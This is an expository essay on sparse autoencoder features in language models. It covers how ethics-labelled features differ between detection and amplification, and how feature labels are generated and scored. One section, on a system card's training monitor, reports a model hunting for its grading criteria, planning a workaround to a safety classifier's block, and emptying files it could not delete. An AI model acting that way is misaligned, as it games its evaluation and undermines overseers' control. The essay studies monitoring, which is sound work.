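# What an ethics feature detects and what it does when amplified

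## What a sparse feature is and why detecting and causing can differ

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, infectious disease or fraud. A researcher can watch a feature to see what the model is processing, or amplify it while the model runs to see what changes.

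An ethics feature here means any feature whose label concerns morality, harm, fairness or deception, such as "unethical" or "gender bias", whatever the feature turns out to do. The label usually comes from the text on which the feature is active, and it can be a very poor guide to what happens when the feature is amplified. Amplifying a "deception" feature may not make the model deceptive. Amplifying a feature that is active on descriptions of wrongdoing may simply make the model say that it cannot help. Whether this feature represents wrongdoing or refusal depends on how it is built and on the parts of the model that come after it.

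### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a convenient way to think about the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in turn computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix and "writes to" it when it adds its result. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

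After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the output matrix (or unembedding), which gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Each logit is essentially the dot product of the final residual stream and that token's entry in the output matrix, so a vector in the stream that points the same way as the entry for "sorry" makes "sorry" more likely.

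### One feature, two sets of weights

Most of a model's neurons are poor units to study because each responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, where the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using a separate, slightly overlapping direction for each one. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

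Take x, the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, the SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc has one row per feature, b_enc is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. The output, a, holds one activation per feature, and nearly all of them are zero. The second line is the decoder. W_dec has one column per feature. The SAE multiplies each column by its feature's activation, then adds the results and another offset to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises a sum of two terms, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives, in slightly different symbols, as ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖a‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises large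 activations. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

For a single feature i the two lines reduce to this:

a_i = σ(e_i · x + b_i), and the feature contributes a_i d_i to x̂

Here e_i is the feature's encoder direction, its row of W_enc, and d_i is its decoder direction, its column of W_dec. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds when it is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) point out that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone. They argue for treating a feature as the pair of directions, because reading with the encoder and writing with the decoder are separate operations, and either can be meaningful without the other.

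(A small caution about "adds". The model runs perfectly well with no SAE attached. The product a_i d_i is the share of the residual stream that the SAE attributes to the feature, and later layers read the residual stream whether or not anyone has decomposed it.)

The training loss has no term for the model's output. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the downstream effects can then serve as an independent check on the features. One of their criteria for a good decomposition is that a feature's effects should be consistent with the conditions under which it fires. Training does not guarantee this consistency, so it has to be tested for each feature.

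The idea that a component can have a detecting side and a promoting side is older than SAEs. In 2021 and 2022 Mor Geva and colleagues described a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, as key-value memories. Each neuron in such a layer has a key, the weights that respond to some pattern in the input, and a value, the vector it adds to the residual stream when the pattern is there, which promotes certain tokens. An SAE feature also has these two sides. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work to describe features by what they promote. It also distinguishes between information that a model encodes and information that it uses, a distinction it credits to Antverg and Belinkov (2022) and to Huang and colleagues (2023). A concept can be detectable in a model's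 internal state even though changing it there makes no difference to what the model writes. Huang and colleagues found neurons that automatic descriptions tied to a concept but that had no causal influence on it. Likewise, an SAE feature that fires on unethical requests is good evidence that the model encodes something about them, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

### Amplification

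To amplify a feature is to set its activation above its natural value while the model runs, which is roughly equivalent to adding its decoder direction to the residual stream. Arad and colleagues replace a_i with a_i + s·a_max, where a_max is the largest activation of any feature at that point and s is a strength that the researcher chooses. The model continues from the altered state, and the researcher compares the text with and without the change. The result depends heavily on the strength and placement of the change. Because the researcher sets the activation by hand, the encoder direction, which determines when the feature fires in ordinary use, has no effect. Only the decoder direction is used. Liu and Deng make the same point about setting a feature to zero, which tests claims about what the feature writes but is the wrong test for claims about what it recognises. A label based on activating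 text and an amplification result are therefore measurements of different weights, so they probably won't always agree.

### A fraud feature that produces a refusal

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up of a short research project on Gemma-2-2b-it (the chat version of a small open model from Google), contains a very clear example. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Erasing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. To find what drives that direction, the project measured it at layer 15 and searched layer 5 for SAE features whose decoder directions would increase it.

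One of the test prompts asked how to get a client to transfer money as payment for a service. Without any intervention, the model gave friendly advice about contracts and invoices. The search found feature 16365, which was automatically labeled "instances of fraud or deceitful activities" and most directly promotes the token "scam". When the researchers added this feature to the prompt at about the highest activation it reaches naturally, the model refused to explain how to scam people and listed the legal consequences of doing so.

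They added the feature only at the tokens of the prompt, not the reply. It therefore changed how the model processed an innocent question, rather than directly adding refusal words to the answer as the model wrote it. Both the text that activates the feature and the token it promotes most are about fraud, and only the behaviour looks like refusal. Someone who saw only the amplified output might label the feature "refusal", which would be the wrong description of nearly everything that activates it.

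Some of the evidence is weak. There were only three prompts, all written by hand to be borderline between complying and refusing, and layer 5 was chosen arbitrarily. A commenter on the post objected that models tend to refuse first and make up the justification afterwards, so a refusal that mentions scams is little evidence of how the model came to refuse. That seems right. Better evidence comes from a direct measurement on another of the prompts, where the selected features moved the model along the refusal direction more than randomly chosen features did.

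### Why the two sides come apart

Detecting and causing can differ partly because a feature's encoder and decoder directions are different vectors. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda calls them the "detection" and "representation" directions and explains the difference by interference between features. As a two-dimensional example, suppose feature A writes (1, 0) and feature B writes (0.6, 0.8), and only B is present, at strength 2, so that x = (1.2, 1.6). An encoder that used A's decoder direction would return 1.2 even though A is absent. An encoder that used (1, −0.75) would return 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and would still return 1 for a unit of A. This better encoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A's decoder direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

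The size of the gap between encoder and decoder directions varies. Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 in a one-layer model, excluding features that rarely fire, while Liu and Deng report that the two directions align closely in the SAEs for Gemma 2. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that the need for sparsity determines encoder directions more than meaning does, and calls the mismatch natural and necessary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an SAE can learn exactly the right decoder direction while the matching encoder almost never beats the others to become active. In that case, a decoder direction that resembles a concept is not evidence that the feature fires on it. This mismatch does little to explain the fraud feature's refusals, which must have another cause, because that feature's two sides agree well.

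Later layers can change what an amplified feature does to the output. Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers, so a vector added at layer 5 passes through about twenty more before it reaches the output matrix. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Its features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to an SAE but stands in for the model's feed-forward neurons, so the comparison is close but not exact. In Haiku, features for particular dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in hacking, feed into features for harmful requests in general, which feed into features for refusal deeper in the model. Amplifying a feature early in that chain can therefore produce an apology. The tracing runs on a simplified replacement for the model, and it gave the researchers a satisfying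 picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A feature's depth matters, as expected if later layers do the converting. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, features mostly respond to the same tokens that their decoder directions point to, but amplifying the features does little to make those tokens more likely in the output. In the last third, amplification does make those tokens more likely, but the features no longer respond to them.

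Liu and Deng found features that mainly alter attention in the next layer, that is, which earlier tokens the model draws information from. Removing features of one such type typically changed the targeted attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did. A list of the words a feature promotes would not show this effect. Context also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that one feature can contribute coherently across many prompts without promoting any fixed set of tokens.

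Finally, detecting and causing can differ because a language model learns to predict what comes next, so it is often useful for a feature that detects A to promote whatever tends to follow A. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, whose remaining weights can at best learn pairings such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for a journal in scientific citations, and predicts the full stop after it. Arad and colleagues amplified a feature that fires on "primary" and got "school school school". Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes "war", as in trade war or bidding war.

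In the data used to train a language model as a chat assistant, refusals follow unethical requests. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm from general text, and that later chat training connects these into a general response to harmful requests. Their evidence is indirect. Feature dictionaries that they trained only on general text contained very few refusal features. If they are right, the refusals in the Gemma case owe as much to the chat training as to feature 16365 itself. A fairly easy check would be to add the same direction to the model as it was before chat training, which should mostly produce talk about scams.

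## Labelling a feature from the text that activates it

An SAE dictionary can hold hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. The usual procedure is to collect text that activates a feature and show a sample to a second model, the explainer, which writes a short description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Pipelines for SAE features follow the same outline but have changed what they show the explainer and how they test the label.

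### From corpus to label

A pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text and records the activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used 10 million tokens. The choice of text greatly affects how often features fire. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in each layer fired fewer than 200 times on that sample, and 15% never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, those figures fell to 15% and 1%.

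Many researchers get their labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing and steering SAE features. Its page for one Gemma 3 feature lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from chat datasets, while its page for a Llama 3.1 feature lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens from a general pretraining corpus. Chat logs contain many more refusals than ordinary web text, so an ethics feature could plausibly get a label about refusals from chat data and a label about crime from a pretraining corpus.

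The next step is to choose passages. Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. They found that the strongest activations alone give concise, specific labels that miss much of what the feature responds to. Sampling evenly across the range can give labels too broad to mean much. Recent pipelines mix the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts snippets into bins by activation strength, adds documents on which the feature is inactive, and asks for a description of at most 20 words. For any feature that matters, the weak activations are worth reading because they often show a second, unrelated meaning.

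All this is cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million features at $200.

### When the explainer also sees promoted tokens

A label on Neuronpedia may draw on more than the text that activates the feature. The site offers several "explanation types", which differ in what they show the explainer. The older *oai_token-act-pair* type follows Bills and colleagues and pairs each token with its activation. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced *np_max-act-logits*, which shows 24 tokens of text around each activation peak, the peak token, the token right after it, and the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most. The more recent *np_acts-logits-general* type uses the same settings but gives the explainer fewer instructions. The *np_max-act* type leaves out the tokens whose logits the feature raises.

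The extra lists can help. For one feature, the older method gave a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the newer one gave "cities", because the promoted tokens were all cities. For another, the older method gave "citation numbers" and the newer one gave "say 8", because the token after every peak was an 8.

The explainer based the label "say 8" on the text that happened to come next in the corpus. The tokens the feature promoted had nothing to do with the number 8, so the label doesn't describe the model's output, even though it sounds as if it does. An ethics feature could get a label such as "say sorry" in the same way, without anyone having amplified the feature.

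Labels also vary with the explainer, and some are broken. Neuronpedia gives one Llama 3.3 feature two labels with the same meaning, "how questions" and a full sentence, which come from different explanation types and explainer models. One stored label for a Gemma 3 feature consists of the explainer's unfinished reasoning, and the Llama 3.1 feature mentioned above has the label "keywords related to various categories of articles or topics". Anyone who quotes a label should also give the explanation type and the explainer.

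### Testing the label

A direct test is to have a language model write new text from the label and see whether the feature fires on it. In the version that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, the model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. They record the feature's highest activation in each sentence and average over each set. The label passes if

m̄_activating > m̄_neutral

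This test is easy to pass because any margin is enough and the neutral sentences can be about an unrelated topic. Given the label "unethical", a model might write five sentences about bribery and five about gardening, and a feature for money or courtrooms could pass. A better test for an ethics feature would use near misses, such as honest payments or bribery described in a legal textbook. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does something similar with existing text by including passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active.

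*FADE* (2025) evaluates labels with four measures and warns that relying on only one can mislead. As *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes them, "clarity" is the generation test, with random text as the comparison, and "purity" measures how well the label separates activating from non-activating text. "Responsiveness" also comes from rating how well existing text matches the label. "Faithfulness" requires steering the model, so it isn't an input test.

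Other tests use only existing text. In Bills and colleagues' simulation method, a model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues added detection, where the model uses the label to judge whether a passage activates the feature, and fuzzing, where it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it.

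A high score on these tests may be weak evidence that the label is accurate. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. The feature's activation peaked on the middle token in 91.3% of the stored examples. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's score drops to 0.880 if the marks on negative examples are placed at random. There was also little sign that the language models had exploited the shortcut. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.85 means very little without the score of a label-free rule for comparison.

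van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together these choices moved scores more than the design of the SAE did. Detection was the most stable measure and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. With a new random draw from the same corpus, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. So it would be a mistake to search for "deception" and simply take the feature with the highest label score.

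### Stance, reading and doing

A correct label can leave out what matters most about an ethics feature. Suppose a feature fires on an editorial against bribery, a boast about paying a bribe, and a crime novel. "Bribery" is a correct label, but a reader can't tell from an activation whether the text is for or against bribery, or who is paying the bribe.

The explainer can make this worse by giving a moral label to a feature that isn't about morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to prevent this in its prompt. The explainer must first describe the topic, style or social behaviour neutrally, and may assign a moral category only if the evidence strongly supports it. It records polarity, such as care versus harm, in a separate field. Recording polarity separately seems like good practice for any ethics feature, though it only helps if the feature distinguishes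 the two poles.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared activations in Gemma-2-2B as it wrote insecure code, insecure code with a "do not use" warning, and safe code. One feature, which Neuronpedia associates with code execution, fired at 150 to 180 in both insecure cases and below 20 in the safe one. An activation of 160 would therefore not show whether the model was warning against the code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model fails to separate describing a vulnerability from implementing it. A simpler explanation is that the feature tracked the insecure code, which was present in both cases.

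Conversely, a model can do something without activating the matching concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. Likewise, some features with deception labels have stayed inactive while a model was lying.

Anthropic had to deal with the difference between reading and doing when it used features to monitor training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners, describes the procedure:

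1. An automated pipeline builds pairs of contrasting texts and uses them to find SAE features for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
2. Anthropic periodically samples transcripts from the later stages of training and records each feature's maximum activation in each one.
3. It flags a transcript if that maximum is in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
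4. A Claude-based pipeline groups the flagged transcripts. Anthropic then discards groups in which the model was merely reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character invokes it.
5. It filters what remains for concerning behaviour, and people review the worst groups.

The fourth step is necessary because the activation does not separate these cases. Something else has to read the transcript to tell them apart. Anthropic doesn't report how much the step removed, which would be useful to anyone planning a similar monitor.

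The procedure did find real incidents. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the filesystem for files showing how its task was scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria.

Stance was harder to establish. In another case, from a separate investigation in the same document, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag in a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the flag later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these things. But a second tool, which turns activations into sentences, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check and not a belief that circumvention was wrong. (The second tool can invent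 details, as Anthropic acknowledges, so this is suggestive at best.)

Anthropic is less careful elsewhere. When the model lacked a tool to delete some files, it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. Anthropic took this to mean that the model represented its action as morally wrong. It may have, but Anthropic inferred the model's stance from the feature's label, and the permissions case gives reason to doubt that inference.

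### A stress test on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how far labels can be trusted on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features, to try to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on sentences closer to the topic. Amplifying it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee. More abstract features, such as one for regret and mourning, also behaved as their labels suggested.

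Other labels did not fit:

| Label | What the feature did |
|---|---|
| references to coffee (layer 29) | fired on "coff", including in "coffin" |
| the word "Morocco" and related concepts | fired on "mor", including in "morals" and "morsel" |
| exposure to hazards or influential experiences | also fired on exposure in photography |
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | fired after "drank", even in "drank poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
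| accountability and oversight in institutional settings | fired on about 94% of all tokens |

The last of these can mislead anyone who looks for ethics features by keyword. A search for "accountability" would return it, but a monitor built on it would trigger almost constantly.

Ronge and colleagues also tried to tell similar features apart. Layer 18 had five features with coffee labels. For each one, they chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured how strongly all five features activated on every list. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have been the most active on its own list. In their table, this was true for two of the five lists. Across the whole model, they found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee, including three with identical labels but different activations and steering effects. An ethics feature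 probably has as many similar features, and "unethical", "immoral" and "wrongdoing" are harder to separate with a word list than "wine" and "WiFi".

These are hand-picked examples from one fairly small model, and Ronge and colleagues don't claim they are representative. The examples show that bad labels are easy to find, but not how common they are.

### Using the label

A label based on the text that activates a feature helps narrow tens of thousands of features to a handful of candidates whose activating passages a person can read. If the label is also tested on suitable near misses, it can support a claim about what the feature detects. Monitoring requires little more than this, provided that something else checks the context.

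Labelling a feature from the text that activates it cannot support a claim about what amplifying the feature does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests claims about what activates a neuron separately from claims about the neuron's effects. Input tests depend only on the encoder side of a feature. Replacing the decoder direction with a random vector would leave the label's generation, detection, fuzzing and simulation scores unchanged, but it would change what amplifying the feature does.

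In practice, training links the two directions, so the label is often a reasonable first guess, as it was for coffee, but it doesn't always predict what amplifying the feature does. Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics", which did fire on "Racing Pigeon", and asked for an example of a bird. The model named the American robin at all three strengths they tried. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at low strength, and to tennis only at twice that strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes a similar point, that a label based on the contexts that activate a feature most can name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on activating text generally predict steered text less well than labels based on the tokens a feature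 promotes.

Some features have an obvious effect on the model's output but no good label based on the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but they could find no simple description of the text that activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6. Someone searching the labels for "reputation" might miss it.

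## Describing a feature by the words it promotes

A feature like that one is easier to describe by the words it makes more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (ACL 2025) developed two labelling methods based on this idea. Vocabulary projection finds the words from the model's weights alone, while token change amplifies the feature and measures which words become more likely. In both methods, an explainer model then turns the list of words into a description.

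### Vocabulary projection

The projection is a single matrix multiplication:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

Here v_f is the feature's decoder direction, W_U is the output matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies to the residual stream just before the output matrix. The result, w, has one number for every token in the vocabulary. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and suppresses those with the lowest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the explainer the top and bottom 50 tokens.

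This invented example uses a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens, and leaves out LayerNorm. A feature fires on accounts of bad conduct, so its label is "unethical". Its decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8).

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Projection | Logit change after adding five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unethical" | (1, 0) | 0.60 | +3.0 |
| "sorry" | (0.2, 1) | 0.92 | +4.6 |
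| "table" | (0, −0.1) | −0.08 | −0.4 |

The number for "sorry" is 0.2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the feature labelled "unethical" promotes "sorry" most. Probabilities depend on the exponentials of the logits, so adding five units multiplies the odds of "sorry" against "unethical" by e^1.6, or about 5. The label can still describe correctly when the feature fires, because that depends on the encoder direction, which this calculation doesn't use.

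The model applies LayerNorm to the whole residual stream, and the feature contributes only part of it. Applying LayerNorm to the decoder direction alone is an approximation, so it's safer to treat w as a ranking of tokens than as a forecast of their logits.

### Token change

Token change requires running the model:

1. Take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public text collection, and record every token's logit at every position.
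2. Run the same passages again with the feature's activation fixed at a high value.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second and average the differences over all 1,024 positions.
4. Give the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the resulting list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call vocabulary projection correlative and token change causal. Vocabulary projection identifies tokens whose rows in the output matrix point the same way as the feature's decoder direction. It compares only weights, so it can't show that those tokens become more likely after the later layers run. Token change compares two runs that differ only in the feature, so any difference in the logits is an effect of the feature.

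Token change and the projection can disagree about which word a feature promotes most. Suppose that in the invented example a later layer responds to the five added units by writing (0, −3). The residual stream then changes by (3, 4) + (0, −3) = (3, 1), and the three logits change by 3.0, 1.6 and −0.1. Token change would rank "unethical" first, while the projection would still rank "sorry" first.

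Token change can also miss effects, because it averages over random text. An effect that appears only when a user asks for something harmful would hardly show up in the list.

The two methods often gave similar descriptions. To describe every feed-forward neuron in Gemma-2 2B, both need two to three orders of magnitude less computation than collecting activating text does, even from a small sample.

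### How well the descriptions predict steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the methods on 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 individual neurons from the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. They sampled the features at random from every layer, using public SAEs for the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. GPT-4o mini wrote the new descriptions. Most of the labels based on activating text came from Neuronpedia and Transluce, a research lab that publishes descriptions of neurons.

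Each description then went through two tests. The input test is the sentence-writing test described above, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the writer. The output test uses steered text:

1. The model continues three openings, such as "I think" and "We", for up to 25 tokens while the researchers hold the feature at a fixed value.
2. They do this at four values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts. They choose the values so that the model's next-token probabilities move a set distance from normal, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.
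3. They produce two more sets of 12 texts by steering with two random features.
4. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, reads the description and picks the set that fits it best. The description passes if the judge picks the right set, so a guess passes one time in three.

One feature was easier to recognise than most. Its description was "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", and its steered texts included an opioid epidemic and an invasion of worms in a barn.

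The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with the input test first and the output test second. "Pooled" means the explainer was given the raw material from all three methods and wrote one description. "Joined" means the researchers pasted the three finished descriptions together. The 95% confidence intervals extend one to three percentage points either way.

| Features | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three, pooled | All three, joined |
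|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2, feed-forward | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 chat, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

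Among the single methods, activating text scores highest on the input test in every row, sometimes by nearly 30 points. The output test results are less consistent than the paper states when it says the reverse holds across all models and feature types. Vocabulary projection trails activating text by more than seven points on Llama's residual stream, and slightly on Llama's feed-forward layers and GPT-2's residual stream. Token change beats activating text in six of the seven settings, by between 0.2 and about seven points. So a list of promoted words is usually a somewhat better guide to steered text than an input-side label, but its advantage is much smaller than the one activating text has on the input test.

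Guessing also inflates the output scores. If the judge recognises the right set for a share p of features and guesses for the rest, its score is p + (1 − p)/3. For Gemma's residual stream, the score of 49.2% from activating text therefore corresponds to recognising 24% of features. The 56.5% from projection corresponds to 35%, and the 66.9% from all three joined corresponds to 50%. For Gemma's feed-forward layers, the score for activating text is barely distinguishable from guessing.

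### Combining the methods

Combining all three methods raised both scores in most settings. On Gemma's residual stream, the joined descriptions beat the best single method by about ten points on the output test, and the pooled descriptions beat it by ten on the input test. For the neurons, however, projection alone gave the best output score.

Joined descriptions usually do best on the output test, probably because they give the judge several chances to find a match. Pooled descriptions do better on the input test, often by a wide margin, probably because a joined description gives the model that writes the sentences several wrong things to write about. With the invented feature, some of the "activating" sentences would be apologies, which may not activate it at all.

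Neuronpedia labels that draw on both activating text and promoted tokens probably still describe mostly the input. The closest equivalent in these experiments is a pool of activating text and projected tokens, without token change. On Gemma's residual stream, this pool scored 52.0 on the output test, only slightly above activating text alone and below projection alone.

A more capable explainer doesn't help much with the output test either. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two tests on two layers each of Gemma-2 9B, Gemma-2 27B and Llama-3.1 8B. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o mini as the writer of Neuronpedia's labels, the input score rose by 13 points on average and the output score by only 3, probably because activating text doesn't contain much of the information that the output test requires.

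He and colleagues also fine-tuned an explainer that takes the decoder direction as input. They rewarded it for descriptions whose example sentences activated the feature, which is an input-side goal, but it still had the best output score in five of the six layers. In the sixth, a layer of Gemma-2 27B, every method scored between 33 and 40, close to chance.

### How noisy the test is

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their output test as fairly noisy, and they found that results from the output-side methods and the combinations depend on the wording of the explainer's prompt. They also tried two projections, multiplying the decoder direction by the output matrix and by the embedding matrix, which holds the model's input token vectors. In Gemma 2 these are the same matrix, so the two versions should give nearly the same words. Their scores were 0.41 and 0.37, and the difference gives a rough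 idea of the noise.

(They made that choice with the input test, which is odd for an output-side method.)

When the researchers doubled the steering strength, the overall results were similar, but more of the text degenerated. A feature for buying things, for example, produced little except the word "purchase".

Human ratings give some support to the automatic scores. A statistical comparison with three graduate students' judgments on 100 features supported using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Six graduate students also rated the descriptions themselves, and their ratings followed the same pattern as the automatic tests, except that vocabulary projection did slightly worse than expected on the output side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this is because people find it hard to spot small changes spread across many texts.

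### How often the two descriptions agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared labels based on activating text with descriptions from vocabulary projection for 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from the feed-forward layers. They sorted the pairs into four groups according to how the two descriptions related.

In 41% of cases, the descriptions were similar. In 23%, they covered different aspects that make sense together, which the paper calls composition. One such feature fires on references to political events and milestones and promotes words for days, weeks and months. Another 23% were abstractions, where the promoted words name a broader concept than the activating text does. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

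The share of all features with unrelated input and output sides could be higher than 13%, because the comparison used only descriptions that had passed both the input and the output test. This left out features whose effect nobody could describe well. The comparison also covered features in general, and ethics features in a chat model could easily have a different split because of the chat training.

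Some of the disagreement may come from the explainer. For one feature in the last group, the description based on activating text was "notable locations, organizations, or events", while the one based on the projection was about self-reflection, identity and themes in philosophy. The token-change description of the same feature mentions the term "general". The explainer seems to have made a philosophical theme out of a few ordinary words. An explainer could do the same with "should" and "wrong" and label a feature as ethical when it isn't, so it is important to check an output-side description against the list of words behind it.

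### Features that never seem to fire

Vocabulary projection needs no activating text, so it can describe dead features, which never fire on the sample corpus. In some of the Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of features were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 of these features. Most prompts were random combinations of the listed words, and the rest were sentences based on the output-side descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features and 9% of the feed-forward ones.

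One revived feature had a projection full of words about games and players. It fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and amplifying the feature made the model write about game balance and looking for people to play with.

This matters for rare kinds of harm, since a feature for one of them could look dead only because the corpus has no text on the subject. But 73% of the revived features fired on a two-token prompt, consisting of a beginning-of-text marker and one word, while only 12% fired on a sentence written by a language model. A two-token prompt is a strange input, and testing random words in the same kind of prompt would show how much the lists contributed.

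### Scoring the effect of an intervention

Paulo and colleagues had already proposed another way to test an output-side description, which they call intervention scoring. It measures how much easier the description becomes to predict after reading steered text:

S = E_x [ E_{i∼G_I(x)} log p(z | i) − E_{g∼G(x)} log p(z | g) ]

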